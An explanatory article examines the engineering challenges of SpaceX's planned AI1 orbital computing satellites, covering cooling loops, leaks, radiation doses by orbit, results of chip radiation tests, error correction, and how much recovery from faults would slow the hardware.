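The best-known pumped system in orbit is on the International Space Station. Water loops collect heat inside the cabin and pass it to two ammonia loops, each with a capacity of about 35 kilowatts. The ammonia loops are outside because ammonia is toxic. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the external system cost up to $500 million, according to Tom's Hardware. AI1 must move about 70 percent more heat than the station's system, and SpaceX wants to build thousands of units.

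The station's loops have worked for two decades, but only with repairs. In July 2010, the pump in one loop failed after running for about three and a half years. The station lost half its external cooling, the crew shut down equipment, and astronauts needed three spacewalks to install a spare. A valve in that spare failed in December 2013, and the repair took two more spacewalks. Ammonia also leaked from a smaller loop that cools some of the station's power equipment. When the leak suddenly worsened in May 2013, astronauts replaced a pump unit to stop it.

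Two failures are too few to estimate pump lifetime reliably, and SpaceX can use newer designs. But either failure would have been permanent on a satellite that nobody visits. The station's second loop kept its computers partly cooled in 2010, and AI1's redundancy has the same purpose.

### Leaks, pumps and hinges

A puncture is the most obvious danger. If AI1's tubes are a centimeter wide and 10 centimeters apart, a panel of 110 square meters has more than a kilometer of them, with about 11 square meters exposed to debris on each side. In December 2022 a hole less than a millimeter across opened in the radiator of a Soyuz spacecraft docked at the station. Coolant sprayed into space for hours. Russia's space agency blamed a micrometeoroid and brought the craft home without a crew. A hole that size in an ammonia loop at 26 atmospheres could release tens of kilograms an hour.

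SpaceX's answer to punctures is the shielding and the spare loop. A cover over the whole radiator would block the infrared that the panel is meant to emit, so designers usually thicken the metal around the tubes and leave the rest bare. A hole in the bare sheet does almost no harm.

The value of the spare loop depends on how the two loops share the panel. If each serves its own half, a leak in one disables half the radiator, and AI1 could sustain about 60 kilowatts. If their tubes alternate across the whole panel, the other loop can still reach all of it after a leak. The working tubes would be twice as far apart, so the panel would lose about 15 percent of its capacity. This arrangement requires channels for both loops in every cold plate and enough capacity in each pump to carry the full load. The phrase "redundant pumped loops" could describe either arrangement.

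If a pump failed and the coolant stopped, a GPU attached to a kilogram of copper would warm by about 3 degrees a second. Chips slow down or switch off when they overheat, so the failure need not destroy anything, but a spare pump would have to take over within seconds to avoid interrupting the work. Running both pumps all the time at reduced speed would avoid the wait for the spare to start, but both would wear.

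The radiator must also unfold after launch. SpaceX has a lot of practice unfolding solar arrays, since every Starlink satellite has one, but those need only wires across their hinges. AI1's radiator needs coolant to cross its hinges through flexible hoses or rotating joints. These must survive the shaking of launch, bend once, and then hold pressure for years. If a panel stuck half open, the satellite would be limited to roughly half its power for life.

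### Coolant without weight

Weightlessness has little effect on a loop that stays entirely liquid, because the pump drives the flow. But bubbles do not rise in orbit, so gas from a leak or an overheated spot can collect in a pump or block a channel in a cold plate. Spacecraft loops have pressurized reservoirs, which keep the liquid from boiling and replace small losses.

A boiling liquid absorbs far more heat per kilogram than one that only warms up, and it does so at a nearly constant temperature, but boiling is hard to control in orbit. Without the buoyancy that lifts bubbles off a hot surface on the ground, they can stay there and keep fresh liquid out. Space Daily's *At the University of Twente, Davoud Jafari's team flew 3D-printed nickel-titanium micropillars* (2026) describes an attempt to solve this with an electric field. The Dutch team boiled liquid on surfaces covered in tiny pillars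 aboard an aircraft whose dives give seconds of weightlessness at a time. This work is still far from a cooling system that must run for years, so a loop without boiling is the safer choice for AI1.

### Worn coatings and cold radiators

White radiator paint darkens under ultraviolet light, radiation and contamination from the spacecraft. This darkening matters mainly if the panel is badly pointed. If the paint went from absorbing 9 percent of sunlight to 30 percent, a panel with one side in full sun would need about 40 percent more area, while a panel that stays within 5 degrees of edge-on to the Sun would need only about 2 percent more.

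If dirt or erosion lowered the coating's emissivity from 0.9 to 0.8, it would emit less infrared, and the July radiator would warm by about 9 degrees at the average load, however well it was pointed. The good paints hold their emissivity much better than their whiteness, so this is less likely than darkening, but AI1 has few degrees to spare.

The radiator's temperature hardly changes for most of the year, but in the three-month eclipse season it falls on every orbit unless a battery keeps the chips running. With the chips off, a panel with the heat capacity of 10 kilograms of aluminum per square meter would cool from 59 °C to 0 °C in about 12 minutes, and to −20 °C by the end of a 20-minute eclipse. Plain water would freeze in the tubes and could burst them. Ammonia would stay liquid, though if the satellite shut down for hours, the radiator could approach even ammonia's freezing point.

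The panel would go through about 1,300 of these cycles a year. In each one, a 10-meter length of aluminum would shrink by nearly two centimeters and then expand again, straining the joints between the panel and materials that expand differently. Keeping the chips running avoids most of this strain but takes 40 kilowatt-hours from the battery in every long eclipse. A compromise is to run some of the chips and let the coolant bypass most of the panel. SpaceX has not said on its Starmind page how AI1 will handle eclipses.

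### A small computer that overheated in orbit

Li and colleagues, at two universities in Beijing, collected data from BUPT-1, a 12U satellite about the size of a small suitcase, in a sun-synchronous orbit at about 490 km. It carried two Raspberry Pi 4B boards, which are cheap hobby computers, and two Atlas 200 DK boards, which are small AI accelerators from Huawei. All four were commercial products without special protection against radiation. The team recorded power, battery charge and surface temperature every few seconds for roughly four months of what it calls a half-year deployment.

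Heat was the first constraint. The boards passed their heat to a shared aluminum surface that was not supposed to exceed 30 °C. One accelerator at full load took about nine hours to heat the surface to that limit, while two together took about 40 minutes. The operating system killed the first task after about 50 minutes, and the satellite switched off the second accelerator after about 110 minutes.

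The battery set the other limit. In normal use, the average depth of discharge, the share of the battery's charge drained, was about 16 percent. Several days of nonstop computing raised it to about 35 percent, above the design limit of 30. The team estimates that an increase from 25 to 30 percent alone shortens the battery's life by about a quarter.

In a later test, the team ran a model that answers questions about images, with about two billion parameters, on BUPT-1 and a sister satellite. Running the model produced heat faster than the cooling could remove it, and the device went from 45 °C to its shutdown temperature of 55 °C in 48 seconds. A request could take several minutes, so none finished with ordinary software. Most finished once the team added software that saves partial results and resumes after each shutdown.

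These results support the critics' view that heat limits a satellite's computing more than processor speed does, but they do not show that AI1 would overheat. BUPT-1's two accelerators draw about 20 watts each, so AI1's chips would release about 3,000 times as much heat as the pair. Yet BUPT-1 had roughly four times as much outer surface per watt of computing as AI1's radiator provides. It still overheated because its temperature limit was low, sunlight and other equipment also warmed it, and it lacked the pump and dedicated radiator that AI1 is designed around.

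The lesson about sharing applies to AI1 because its 72 GPUs will also depend on a single cooling system, so the software that assigns work to them will have to account for the spare cooling they share. The battery figures apply mainly to the eclipse season. The BUPT-1 team saw no radiation errors, but that result is harder to extend to AI1, which would expose much more silicon, made with much smaller transistors, for years instead of months.

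## What does radiation do to AI chips, and how much can they take?

Radiation in orbit consists of fast charged particles, which pass through a chip and leave behind energy and loose electric charge. They come from three sources. Earth's magnetic field traps protons and electrons in two doughnut-shaped regions, the Van Allen belts. The Sun releases bursts of protons during solar storms. Cosmic rays, which are atomic nuclei from exploded stars and other distant sources, arrive constantly but in small numbers.

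Physicists measure a particle's energy in electronvolts, the energy an electron gains from one volt. In *Radiation Environments for Low Earth Orbit Space Stations*, NASA's Minow (2024) gives energies of up to hundreds of megaelectronvolts (MeV, millions of electronvolts) for trapped particles and solar protons, and hundreds to thousands of MeV for cosmic rays. Minow also calculated ten-year doses for orbits between 400 and 800 km. Trapped particles supplied most of the dose, even when the calculation included a solar storm of a size that occurs about once a century.

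### How the dose depends on the orbit

Dose is the energy that a material absorbs per kilogram. It is traditionally measured in rads, and one rad is a hundredth of a joule per kilogram. Google expects its planned AI satellites to absorb 750 rad over five years, which would warm silicon by only about a hundredth of a degree if it arrived all at once. The harm comes from the particles' effects on individual atoms and charges rather than from heating.

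Earth's magnetic field is off-center and tilted, so the inner radiation belt, which holds most of the energetic protons, dips lowest over Brazil and the South Atlantic. A satellite at 600 km flies through this region, the South Atlantic Anomaly, several times a day and receives most of its proton dose there. NASA's *Space Radiation Effects on Electronic Components in Low-Earth Orbit* (1996), a guide for designers, attributes bit flips in altimeters and errors in the Space Shuttle's star tracker to the anomaly.

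Electrons from the outer belt reach low altitudes closer to the poles, mostly between latitudes of 45 and 85 degrees. The magnetic field also gives less protection there against solar protons and cosmic rays. A sun-synchronous satellite crosses these zones four times per orbit.

Altitude affects the radiation dose most. *APEXRAD*, a page in the CREME set of online radiation tools, gives yearly doses from a US Air Force model based on satellite measurements from 1994 to 1996. Behind 11.6 mm of aluminum, in an orbit tilted 70 degrees to the equator, the dose is 10 rad a year at 300 km, 80 at 500 km and 1,600 at 1,000 km. In an orbit tilted 35 degrees, it is 180 rad a year at 500 km and 3,600 at 1,000 km. A satellite in the less tilted orbit avoids the poles but spends more time at the latitudes of the South Atlantic Anomaly.

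SpaceX plans to put most of Starmind in the harsher orbits. In its March filing, SpaceX gave the FCC a representative layout of 998,240 satellites, half near 700 km and half approaching 1,000 km. At each height, about half would fly in sun-synchronous orbits and half in orbits tilted 30 degrees.

The estimates below are for chips behind about 10 mm of aluminum. The higher figure in each range comes from interpolating between the APEXRAD doses, using the 70-degree orbit for sun-synchronous satellites and the 35-degree orbit for the rest. The lower figure comes from scaling Google's estimate of 150 rad a year at 650 km by the same ratios between orbits.

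| Orbit | Satellites in SpaceX's layout | Rad per year | Rad over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun-synchronous, about 600 km (reported for AI1) | | 110–170 | 550–850 |
| Sun-synchronous, 650 km (Google's design) | | 150–230 | 750–1,150 |
| Sun-synchronous, 707–744 km | 244,882 | 240–380 | 1,200–1,900 |
| Sun-synchronous, 967–1,002 km | 253,858 | 1,000–1,500 | 5,000–7,500 |
| Tilted 30 degrees, 686–718 km | 249,750 | 500–800 | 2,500–4,000 |
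| Tilted 30 degrees, 946–978 km | 249,750 | 2,000–3,100 | 10,000–15,500 |

At 600 km, AI1 would take about a quarter less radiation than Google's satellites. Near 1,000 km, it would take six or seven times as much as Google's if it flew in a sun-synchronous orbit, and about 13 times as much if it flew in an orbit inclined 30 degrees.

Any of these figures could be wrong by a factor of two. *A Comparison of Trapped Particle Models in Low Earth Orbit* (2021) found that two standard models, AP8 and AP9, give dramatically different numbers of trapped protons. An older estimate, from *Charged particle radiation environment for the spacelab and other missions*, fits the table fairly well. It puts the dose at 2.5 rad a day, or about 900 a year, at 800 km in a 28.5-degree orbit, behind the equivalent of 18.5 mm of aluminum.

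Radiation doses are a little higher during the quiet part of the Sun's 11-year cycle, when the upper atmosphere shrinks and removes fewer trapped protons. The APEXRAD doses are for this part of the cycle, which should next come around 2030, in the middle of the first AI1 satellites' working lives.

### Slow damage and sudden errors

Total ionizing dose harms a chip gradually. Radiation knocks electrons loose in the chip's insulating layers, and some of the resulting positive charge is trapped there. As this charge builds up, transistors switch at the wrong voltage and leak current when they should be off. The chip draws more power, becomes unreliable and eventually fails.

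Particles also knock atoms out of place in the crystal. Xapsos (2023) treats this displacement damage, which engineers call non-ionizing dose, as a separate category. It does little to digital chips but gradually weakens solar cells and lasers, so on AI1 it matters mainly for the solar panels and laser links.

One particle is enough to cause a single-event effect, and the result depends on where the particle strikes. In a memory cell, the sudden charge can flip a bit. In a logic circuit, the charge causes a brief false signal, which does harm only if the circuit stores it. In the circuits that control a processor, the charge can make the processor hang until it is restarted.

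Latch-up is more dangerous. The layout of an ordinary chip accidentally creates stacks of four silicon layers that can act as switches. If a particle turns one on, a large current flows until the power is cut. According to NASA's guide, the current can damage a chip within microseconds, and some of the damage may appear only later. Latch-up generally needs more than a volt to persist, and the core of a modern GPU runs below one volt, so the input and output circuits, which run at higher voltages, are usually at greater risk.

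Power transistors can fail in other ways. A strike can burn one out or break through the thin insulating layer that controls it, and NASA describes both failures as fatal to the part. AI1 will need many power transistors to convert the output of its solar panels to the low voltages its chips use, and even a radiation-tolerant GPU can't run without a working power supply.

### Are the newest chips the most vulnerable?

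A memory cell stores a bit as the presence or absence of electric charge. Benjamin Lee explained to Engadget that the charge representing a 1 shrinks as transistors get smaller. In a recent chip, a few thousand stray electrons may be enough to flip a bit.

Lower voltages and faster clocks make this worse. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* that smaller transistors and lower operating voltages have made GPUs increasingly prone to such errors. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which describes an AI accelerator for satellites, says that one particle more often flips several bits at once in chips with smaller transistors. Simple error-correcting codes can repair one wrong bit in a group but not several.

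However, a smaller cell is also less likely to be hit, and it collects less of the charge that a passing particle leaves. Google's researchers note that sensitivity to single particles historically fell as chips advanced, but that this trend ends beyond the 5-nanometer generation. NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs belong to the 3-nanometer generation, so Lee's concern is reasonable for AI1, though how much worse Rubin will be is unknown.

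The number of errors also depends on how many bits a chip holds. *Safe-NEureka* cites an upset rate of about 4.7 per billion bits per day for a commercial 28-nanometer memory in geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up. At that rate, a large GPU, with roughly a billion bits of cache, would have about five bit flips a day, and 72 GPUs would have more than 300. AI1 will fly in a different environment with different memory, but the example shows how a low error rate per bit can still produce daily errors in a rack.

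Smaller transistors have thinner insulating layers that trap less charge, so modern logic often withstands a higher total dose of accumulated radiation than older logic did. Lee's warning therefore applies to sudden errors, not gradual wear.

### What aluminum can stop

A charged particle loses energy to the electrons in any material it crosses until it stops. A few millimeters of aluminum stop most of the trapped electrons, which produce some X-rays as they slow down. *Determining Ionizing Doses in Medium Earth Orbits Using Long-Term GPS Particle Measurements* (2020) shows that 2.5 mm also stops protons below 20 MeV. Ten millimeters stops protons below about 48 MeV, but stopping a 1,000 MeV cosmic-ray proton would take about a meter and a half of aluminum.

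The first layer of metal therefore removes most of the dose, and further layers remove much less. In the APEXRAD figures for a 1,000 km orbit tilted 70 degrees, an unshielded part takes 260,000 rad a year. About 2 mm of aluminum reduces that to 3,600 rad, and 11.6 mm reduces it only to 1,600. In the 35-degree orbit, where energetic protons make up more of the radiation, thickening the aluminum from 5.9 to 11.6 mm reduces the dose by just 10 percent.

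Thicker metal also slows some protons without stopping them. A slow proton leaves more energy in each micrometer of silicon than a fast one, so the protons that barely get through the shield do the most ionizing damage. *An Assessment of the Space Radiation Environment* (2015), a study of a Malaysian satellite in a near-equatorial orbit, found that making the shield thicker than about 4 mm gave little added protection against trapped protons.

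Shielding is even less effective against bit flips. The fastest protons pass through the shield and cause many of these errors by hitting silicon nuclei and breaking off heavy fragments. Cosmic rays also pass through, and some produce extra neutrons when they strike the shield's atoms. NASA's 1996 guide calls shielding commercial chips "a futile effort", especially against bit flips and latch-up. That is broadly right about these single-event effects but too pessimistic about total dose, because the first few millimeters of shielding are extremely effective at reducing it. A designer should add enough metal to control the gradual damage, then rely on the chips and software to handle the errors, because more metal adds weight for little benefit.

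### Google's test

The most relevant published test is Google's. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) put a Trillium TPU, one of Google's data center AI chips, in a 67 MeV proton beam at a cyclotron in Davis, California. They also tested the AMD-based server that controls the chip. They call these the first published radiation results for an AI accelerator of this class.

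The beam was eight centimeters wide, enough to cover the processor and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. The team left the heat sinks on so the chip could run at full power, and aimed the beam from below. The protons crossed about a millimeter of aluminum chassis, a second heat sink and a circuit board before reaching the silicon, so they arrived with a range of energies below 67 MeV.

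The 10 mm of aluminum often mentioned with this test is the shielding Google assumed when it calculated a dose in orbit of about 150 rad a year. It was not in the test beam. The beam delivered between 2 and 1,000 rad a minute, so the chip received a year's orbital dose in 75 minutes at the lowest rate and nine seconds at the highest.

During the exposure, the TPU ran memory tests, heavy calculations that used little memory, and a complete transformer, the type of model behind most chatbots. The memory was the first part to show irregularities, after 2,000 rad, nearly three times the 750 rad expected over five years. The other tests kept running up to 15,000 rad, the most that any chip received, and the team found no permanent failure from accumulated dose.

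Single-event effects appeared throughout. The yearly figures here assume 150 rad a year:

| Event | Average dose per event | Events per year |
|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption in a TPU | about 17 rad (14.4 to 20, depending on the workload) | 9 |
| Uncorrectable error in a TPU's memory | 44 rad | 3.4 |
| TPU system crash | 5,000 rad | 0.03 |
| Crash caused by the host's processor | 450 rad | 0.33 |
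| Crash caused by the host's memory | 400 rad | 0.38 |

Silent data corruption, in which the chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error, came mainly from the processor's logic and the small, fast memory on the same piece of silicon. Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Centers In Space?* wrongly names HBM as the part most affected by single particles. HBM was the most sensitive to total dose, but its single-event errors were less frequent and triggered error reports.

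Google estimates that a TPU answering one request a second would make a silent error in about one of every three million answers. Its researchers consider that rate probably acceptable for inference but say the effect on training needs further study. A satellite with 72 TPUs would have nearly two silent errors a day and an uncorrectable memory error every day and a half. The errors would come in bursts, because the satellite would encounter most of the protons while crossing the South Atlantic Anomaly. A solar storm could also raise the error rate on thousands of satellites at once as they crossed the poles.

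Google's result is reassuring for AI1 at 600 km, where the chips would take 12 to 18 years to absorb 2,000 rad, but much less so for the rest of Starmind. The memory would reach that dose within two years in the sun-synchronous orbits near 1,000 km, and within about one year in the highest 30-degree orbits. Roughly three-quarters of the satellites in SpaceX's layout would pass it within five years.

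A chip can keep working past 2,000 rad, since Google's TPU ran complete workloads long after its memory tests became irregular. But even a tolerance of 15,000 rad would leave little or no margin for five years in the highest 30-degree orbits, and extra aluminum shielding would help only slightly. SpaceX currently has clearance only for the bands below 600 km, so a good radiation record for the first satellites would be weak evidence of how chips would fare in the orbits planned for most of the others.

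### Tests of NVIDIA's chips

NASA has tested several of NVIDIA's commercial GPUs, none of them data center models. *Proton Testing of nVidia GTX 1050 GPU* (Wyrwas, 2017) describes exposing a gaming GPU to 200 MeV protons at a cancer therapy center in Massachusetts. NASA's *NVidia Jetson TX2 SEE Test Report* describes a similar 2018 test of a small module for robots and other devices.

*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that no GPU in NASA's studies failed permanently at doses up to 6,000 rad, though radiation periodically forced resets and reboots. It concludes that commercial GPUs could last five years even at 1,600 km, where it estimates a dose of 1,000 rad a year behind 20 mm of water and aluminum. That estimate looks low. APEXRAD's figure is 1,600 rad at 1,000 km behind 11.6 mm of aluminum, and trapped protons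 become more numerous above that height.

A newer module, the Jetson AGX Orin, lasted longer. *Single Event Effects and Total Ionizing Dose Radiation Testing of NVIDIA Jetson* reports initial results in which it worked up to 19,000 rad. The researchers tested the whole module, expecting supporting parts such as voltage regulators and memory to be more sensitive than the main chip. A rack has thousands of these parts, and any of them could limit how much radiation the rack can take.

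A test of a smaller AI accelerator also suggests that the supporting parts are a source of faults. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes an image-recognition model running on a programmable chip under a beam of 20 to 58 MeV protons. All nine faults began while the beam was wide enough to cover the memory and other circuits on the board, and none began when it covered only a small area centered on the main chip. In some cases, the software kept running and the system's logs, memory check and power readings looked normal, so an operator could not have relied on them to detect a fault.

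### What the tests leave out

Protons make up most of the radiation in AI1's orbit, but a proton beam does not reproduce the effects of the heavy nuclei in cosmic rays. A particle loses energy at a rate that rises with the square of its charge. An iron nucleus has 26 times the charge of a proton, so at the same speed it deposits nearly 700 times as much energy over the same distance. Protons partly reproduce this effect by knocking fragments out of silicon nuclei, but the fragments travel a few micrometers at most. A chip that survives a proton beam can therefore still suffer destructive latch-up from a heavy nucleus.

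Casey (2022) describes NASA tests that exposed small AI accelerators from Intel and Google to gamma rays, heavy ions and high-energy protons. The gamma-ray test used 14 devices of each make. Embedded Computing Design's *NASA Testing Confirms EdgeCortix SAKURA-II Radiation Resilience* reports good heavy-ion results for another small AI chip, though the favorable assessment comes from the chip's manufacturer. Data center GPUs are harder to test with heavy ions because the beams from most particle accelerators penetrate only a short distance, and the GPU's heat sink and packaging obstruct them.

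Another weakness is that too few chips were tested. The 15,000 rad that one TPU received equals 20 five-year missions in Google's orbit. Even if no proton did permanent damage, the test would show with 95 percent confidence only that each chip's chance of being lost over five years is below about 15 percent. At 15 percent, AI1 would lose about 11 of its 72 GPUs. The true rate is probably much lower, but SpaceX would need to test more chips to establish that.

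A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM, nine times as much as a Trillium TPU. If each gigabyte were as sensitive to radiation as Trillium's, 72 Rubin GPUs in Google's orbit would have about six uncorrectable memory errors a day, or between four and five at 600 km. Rubin's memory is a newer type with different error correction, so the real rate could be much higher or lower.

Neither NVIDIA nor SpaceX appears to have published radiation results for Vera Rubin or for Space-1, the Rubin module that NVIDIA offers for spacecraft. NVIDIA's *Space Computing* advertises up to 25 times more AI computing per GPU for Space-1. SpaceX's Starmind page does not mention radiation.

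SAE Media Group's *NVIDIA’s Space 1 Vera Rubin Brings Data Center Computing to Orbit* quotes NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang as saying "Thor is radiation approved". Thor is a much smaller NVIDIA chip for robots and vehicles, and it lacks HBM, the part of Google's TPU that was affected first by accumulated radiation, so its approval is weak evidence that Rubin can tolerate radiation. Starcloud, a startup, has had NVIDIA H100 data center GPUs in orbit since November 2025 and told Engadget that such hardware could last as long there as on the ground. A long operating record from those GPUs would be better evidence, at least for orbits with similar radiation.

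### Why SpaceX cannot simply use hardened chips

Manufacturers have made radiation-hardened processors for decades. NASA's 1996 guide lists a typical limit of 2,000 to 10,000 rad for commercial parts and more than 200,000 rad for hardened ones. It also lists an error rate per bit at least 100,000 times lower for hardened parts. Designers can build the transistors on an insulating layer, which prevents latch-up, and add components to each memory cell so that flipping a bit takes more charge.

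Those changes make chips slower. A memory cell that resists a sudden pulse of charge from a particle also responds more slowly to a deliberate signal, and extra components take up space that could hold more processors. The market for hardened chips is also small, so manufacturers rarely redesign the latest chips for it. Van Berkel notes that hardened chips trail commercial ones by several generations.

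Hardened chips are therefore far slower than AI GPUs. The RAD5545, one of the faster hardened general-purpose processors, performs about 3.7 billion calculations a second. NVIDIA's peak figure for its orbital rack works out at 50 million billion a second for each GPU, more than ten million times as many. That figure is for very low-precision arithmetic, which suits AI, but at high precision the GPU would still be thousands of times faster. Van Berkel concludes that hardening is "not an option" for cost-effective AI computing in orbit.

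NASA's guide advises the opposite, warning that commercial parts save little money and greatly increase risk. The guide covers low-orbit spacecraft in general, but the only program NASA lists as having certified the practice is the Space Shuttle, where a failed part could endanger a crew and a slow computer was good enough. A wrong answer from one of AI1's GPUs would usually do far less harm, and a slow computer would defeat the satellite's purpose.

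SpaceX can still use hardened chips where a failure could mean losing the whole satellite. Van Berkel reports that Starlink satellites already carry hardened versions of two commercial chips, and Li and colleagues recommend choosing between hardened and commercial parts for each function. On AI1, a small hardened controller could steer the satellite, run the pumps and cut power to any GPU that suddenly drew too much current. Cutting the power would end a latch-up, though the controller might not act quickly enough to save the chip.

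## What happens when chips make errors or fail and nobody can repair them?

Commercial GPUs will make errors in orbit, so AI1 has to catch those errors while it works. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, sorts the responses by how much hardware each interrupts. The chip first tries to correct the error or repeat the operation. If that fails, software moves the work to other chips and cuts power to the affected module. Larger faults require switching off a whole satellite and using a reserve, or dropping the least urgent work across many satellites.

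### Correcting a flipped bit

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits beside the data. The Hamming code, a simple version, protects four data bits with three check bits. Suppose the data bits are 1011. The memory puts them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit group, and puts check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit makes the number of 1s even across a particular set of four positions. The stored group is 0110011, and a particle then flips position 6:

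| Check | Positions covered | As stored (0110011) | After the flip (0110001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 1: even | 0, 1, 0, 1: even |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 1, 1: even | 1, 1, 0, 1: odd |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 0, 1, 1: even | 0, 0, 0, 1: odd |

Checks 2 and 4 fail, and 2 + 4 = 6, which is the position of the wrong bit. The memory flips it back.

This code cannot correct two flips in one group. If positions 6 and 7 both flip, only check 1 fails, so the memory wrongly changes position 1, which was right. Adding an eighth bit that makes the total number of 1s even lets the memory detect that two bits have flipped, but not identify which two. It then reports an uncorrectable error, like those that Google's TPU reported in the proton beam.

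Server memory typically adds eight check bits to each group of 64 data bits. The memory controller can also "scrub" the memory, reading through it regularly to correct single flipped bits before a second bit flips in the same group. Scrubbing doesn't help when one particle flips several neighboring bits at once, so designers assign neighboring bits to different groups or use stronger error-correcting codes.

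### Checking the arithmetic

Error-correcting memory can't catch a multiplication that goes wrong inside the processor. Spacecraft often deal with this through lockstep processing, in which two chips perform each calculation and compare their results (SiliconANGLE, 2026). When NVIDIA showed its Space-1 module in March, the picture appeared to include a pair of Vera Rubin chips, and SiliconANGLE suggested that the module might support lockstep. Running AI1's 72 GPUs in lockstep would give them the computing power of 36.

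AI work allows a check that takes much less computation, because most of the work consists of multiplying matrices (large grids of numbers). To check the product of matrices A and B, software multiplies A by the row sums of B, which should give the row sums of the product. Multiplying two matrices of 4,000 rows and columns takes 128 billion arithmetic operations, while the check takes about 100 million, or less than 0.1 percent. The actual overhead is higher because the chip has to fetch the numbers again. Rounding also makes the sums differ slightly even when the chip has made no error, so the check has to ignore small differences and will miss small errors.

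Researchers at the University of Trento have tested a related approach. They run neural networks on GPUs and other AI chips under radiation, find which calculations go wrong, and add code that stops those errors from spreading. They also retrain the networks to cope with errors. They report correcting up to 90 percent of errors while slowing the computer by less than 2 percent. If AI1 corrected 90 percent, and its GPUs made silent errors as often as TPUs would in Google's planned orbit, one silent error would get through every five or six days instead of nearly two a day.

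### One bad answer or a damaged model

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A bit flip during inference can therefore spoil the rest of an answer, but the next request starts afresh. A flip in the model's stored parameters is worse because it can affect every answer until software reloads the parameters from a clean copy. *Radiation-Resilient AI for Small Satellites* (2026) describes a small protective module that can restore a corrupted model to nearly normal accuracy within minutes, without help from the ground, if its code can correct the pattern of damage.

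The harm also depends on which bit flips. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, flipping the last bit of a parameter of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, which hardly matters. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would overwhelm any sum that included it. NVFP4, the 4-bit format behind NVIDIA's peak figure for its orbital rack, limits this danger because no stored value can exceed 6 before scaling. However, each block of 16 values shares a scale factor, and a flip in that factor changes all 16.

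Musk argued in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a few flipped bits would not matter in a model with trillions of parameters, and that ordinary programs are more sensitive. He is right about most bits in most parameters. But the GPUs also run ordinary programs that schedule work and move data, and a flipped bit in one of those can stop the whole computation.

Training tolerates errors less well than inference. Each chip calculates how the parameters should change, and the chips then average their results. A wrong value on one chip can reach all the others within one step, and every later step starts from the altered parameters. A very large error usually visibly disrupts training, so engineers can go back to an earlier checkpoint. A small one may go unnoticed, and later steps may correct it or compound it.

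### Restarts, checkpoints and other satellites

Some particle strikes make a processor hang. A watchdog timer, a simple circuit that monitors a regular signal from the processor, restarts it when the signal stops. The GPU then has to reload its model, which can take minutes, and loses any answers in progress. NVIDIA's data center GPUs since the A100 of 2020 can often limit the damage from an uncorrectable memory error to the program that was using the bad data. They can also replace a faulty row of memory with a spare one at the next reset.

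A training run would lose all its progress in a restart without checkpoints, which are saved copies of the parameters and other data needed to resume. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. A standard approximation gives the best interval:

interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If saving a checkpoint takes one minute and failures come every 200 minutes, the best interval between checkpoints is 20 minutes. Saving then takes 5 percent of the time and repeated work takes another 5 percent. Checkpoints don't protect against silent errors, because they may save the corrupted data too.

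Inference has a simpler backup because the request can be sent to another satellite. The laser links should make this possible if the second satellite has the same model loaded. That satellite would have to reprocess the conversation, so the user would wait a little longer. This works well for scattered faults, but less well during a solar storm.

### What SpaceX and NVIDIA have disclosed

SpaceX plans to handle radiation by flying commercial chips in a modified rack and recovering from their errors. In August, NVIDIA (2026) described the first Starmind satellite as using an "optimized" Vera Rubin NVL72. According to StorageReview's *SpaceXAI Adopts NVIDIA Vera CPUs for Grok*, the two companies were adapting the rack to constraints that included reliability, while keeping the same software as on the ground.

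Kyber Galaxy, the rack NVIDIA announced in December, tolerates radiation, recovers from bit flips and uses materials that release little gas in a vacuum, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). NVIDIA added its usual caveat that it will offer features when and if they are available. It calls the design "space-qualified", but outsiders can check little of that claim without a dose limit, an error rate or an expected lifetime. GeekRadar points out that the useful figure for a customer is how often recovery interrupts the work.

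NVIDIA (2026) notes that its products have run AI in orbit since 2018, from small Jetson modules to GPUs of the H100's generation. That experience helps with software and mechanical design, but it is weaker evidence about how a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs would cope with radiation, because the rack has far more memory for particles to hit.

Several basic facts are still missing. SpaceX and NVIDIA do not appear to have disclosed:

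- how much shielding surrounds the GPUs
- how many of the 72 GPUs, if any, are spares
- what failure rate they expect
- how long AI1 should last

SpaceX does not mention repair on its Starmind page. Its Starlink satellites have a design life of about five years, and it is reasonable to assume the same for AI1.

### How much would recovery slow AI1?

Error-correcting memory doesn't add to the slowdown that Benjamin Lee warned of, since data centers on the ground use it too. The extra slowdown in orbit comes from checking more of the arithmetic and recovering more often. Trento's result suggests that the checking could add little to it.

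The GPU time lost to recovery depends on how many GPUs each error stops. The table below uses the rough estimate from Google's test, scaled up to Rubin's larger memory, and assumes that recovering from each uncorrectable memory error takes ten minutes. Each of Kyber Galaxy's computing blades holds four GPUs.

| Orbit | Uncorrectable memory errors per day | Computing lost if each error stops all 72 GPUs | Computing lost if each error stops one blade |
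|---|---|---|---|
| Sun-synchronous, 600 km | 4–5 | 3% | 0.2% |
| Sun-synchronous, near 1,000 km | about 40 | 28% | 1.5% |
| Tilted 30 degrees, near 960 km | about 80 | 56% | 3% |

At 600 km, Lee is right in principle, but errors slow inference only a little. In the higher orbits planned for much of Starmind, the slowdown could be severe if SpaceX runs one large model across the whole rack, because an error on any GPU could stop all of them. Running smaller models on separate groups of GPUs would limit the loss. NVIDIA also offers Kyber Galaxy in a smaller class, NVL4, which might suit the harsher orbits better. The error rates are uncertain, and faster recovery would reduce every slowdown figure in proportion.

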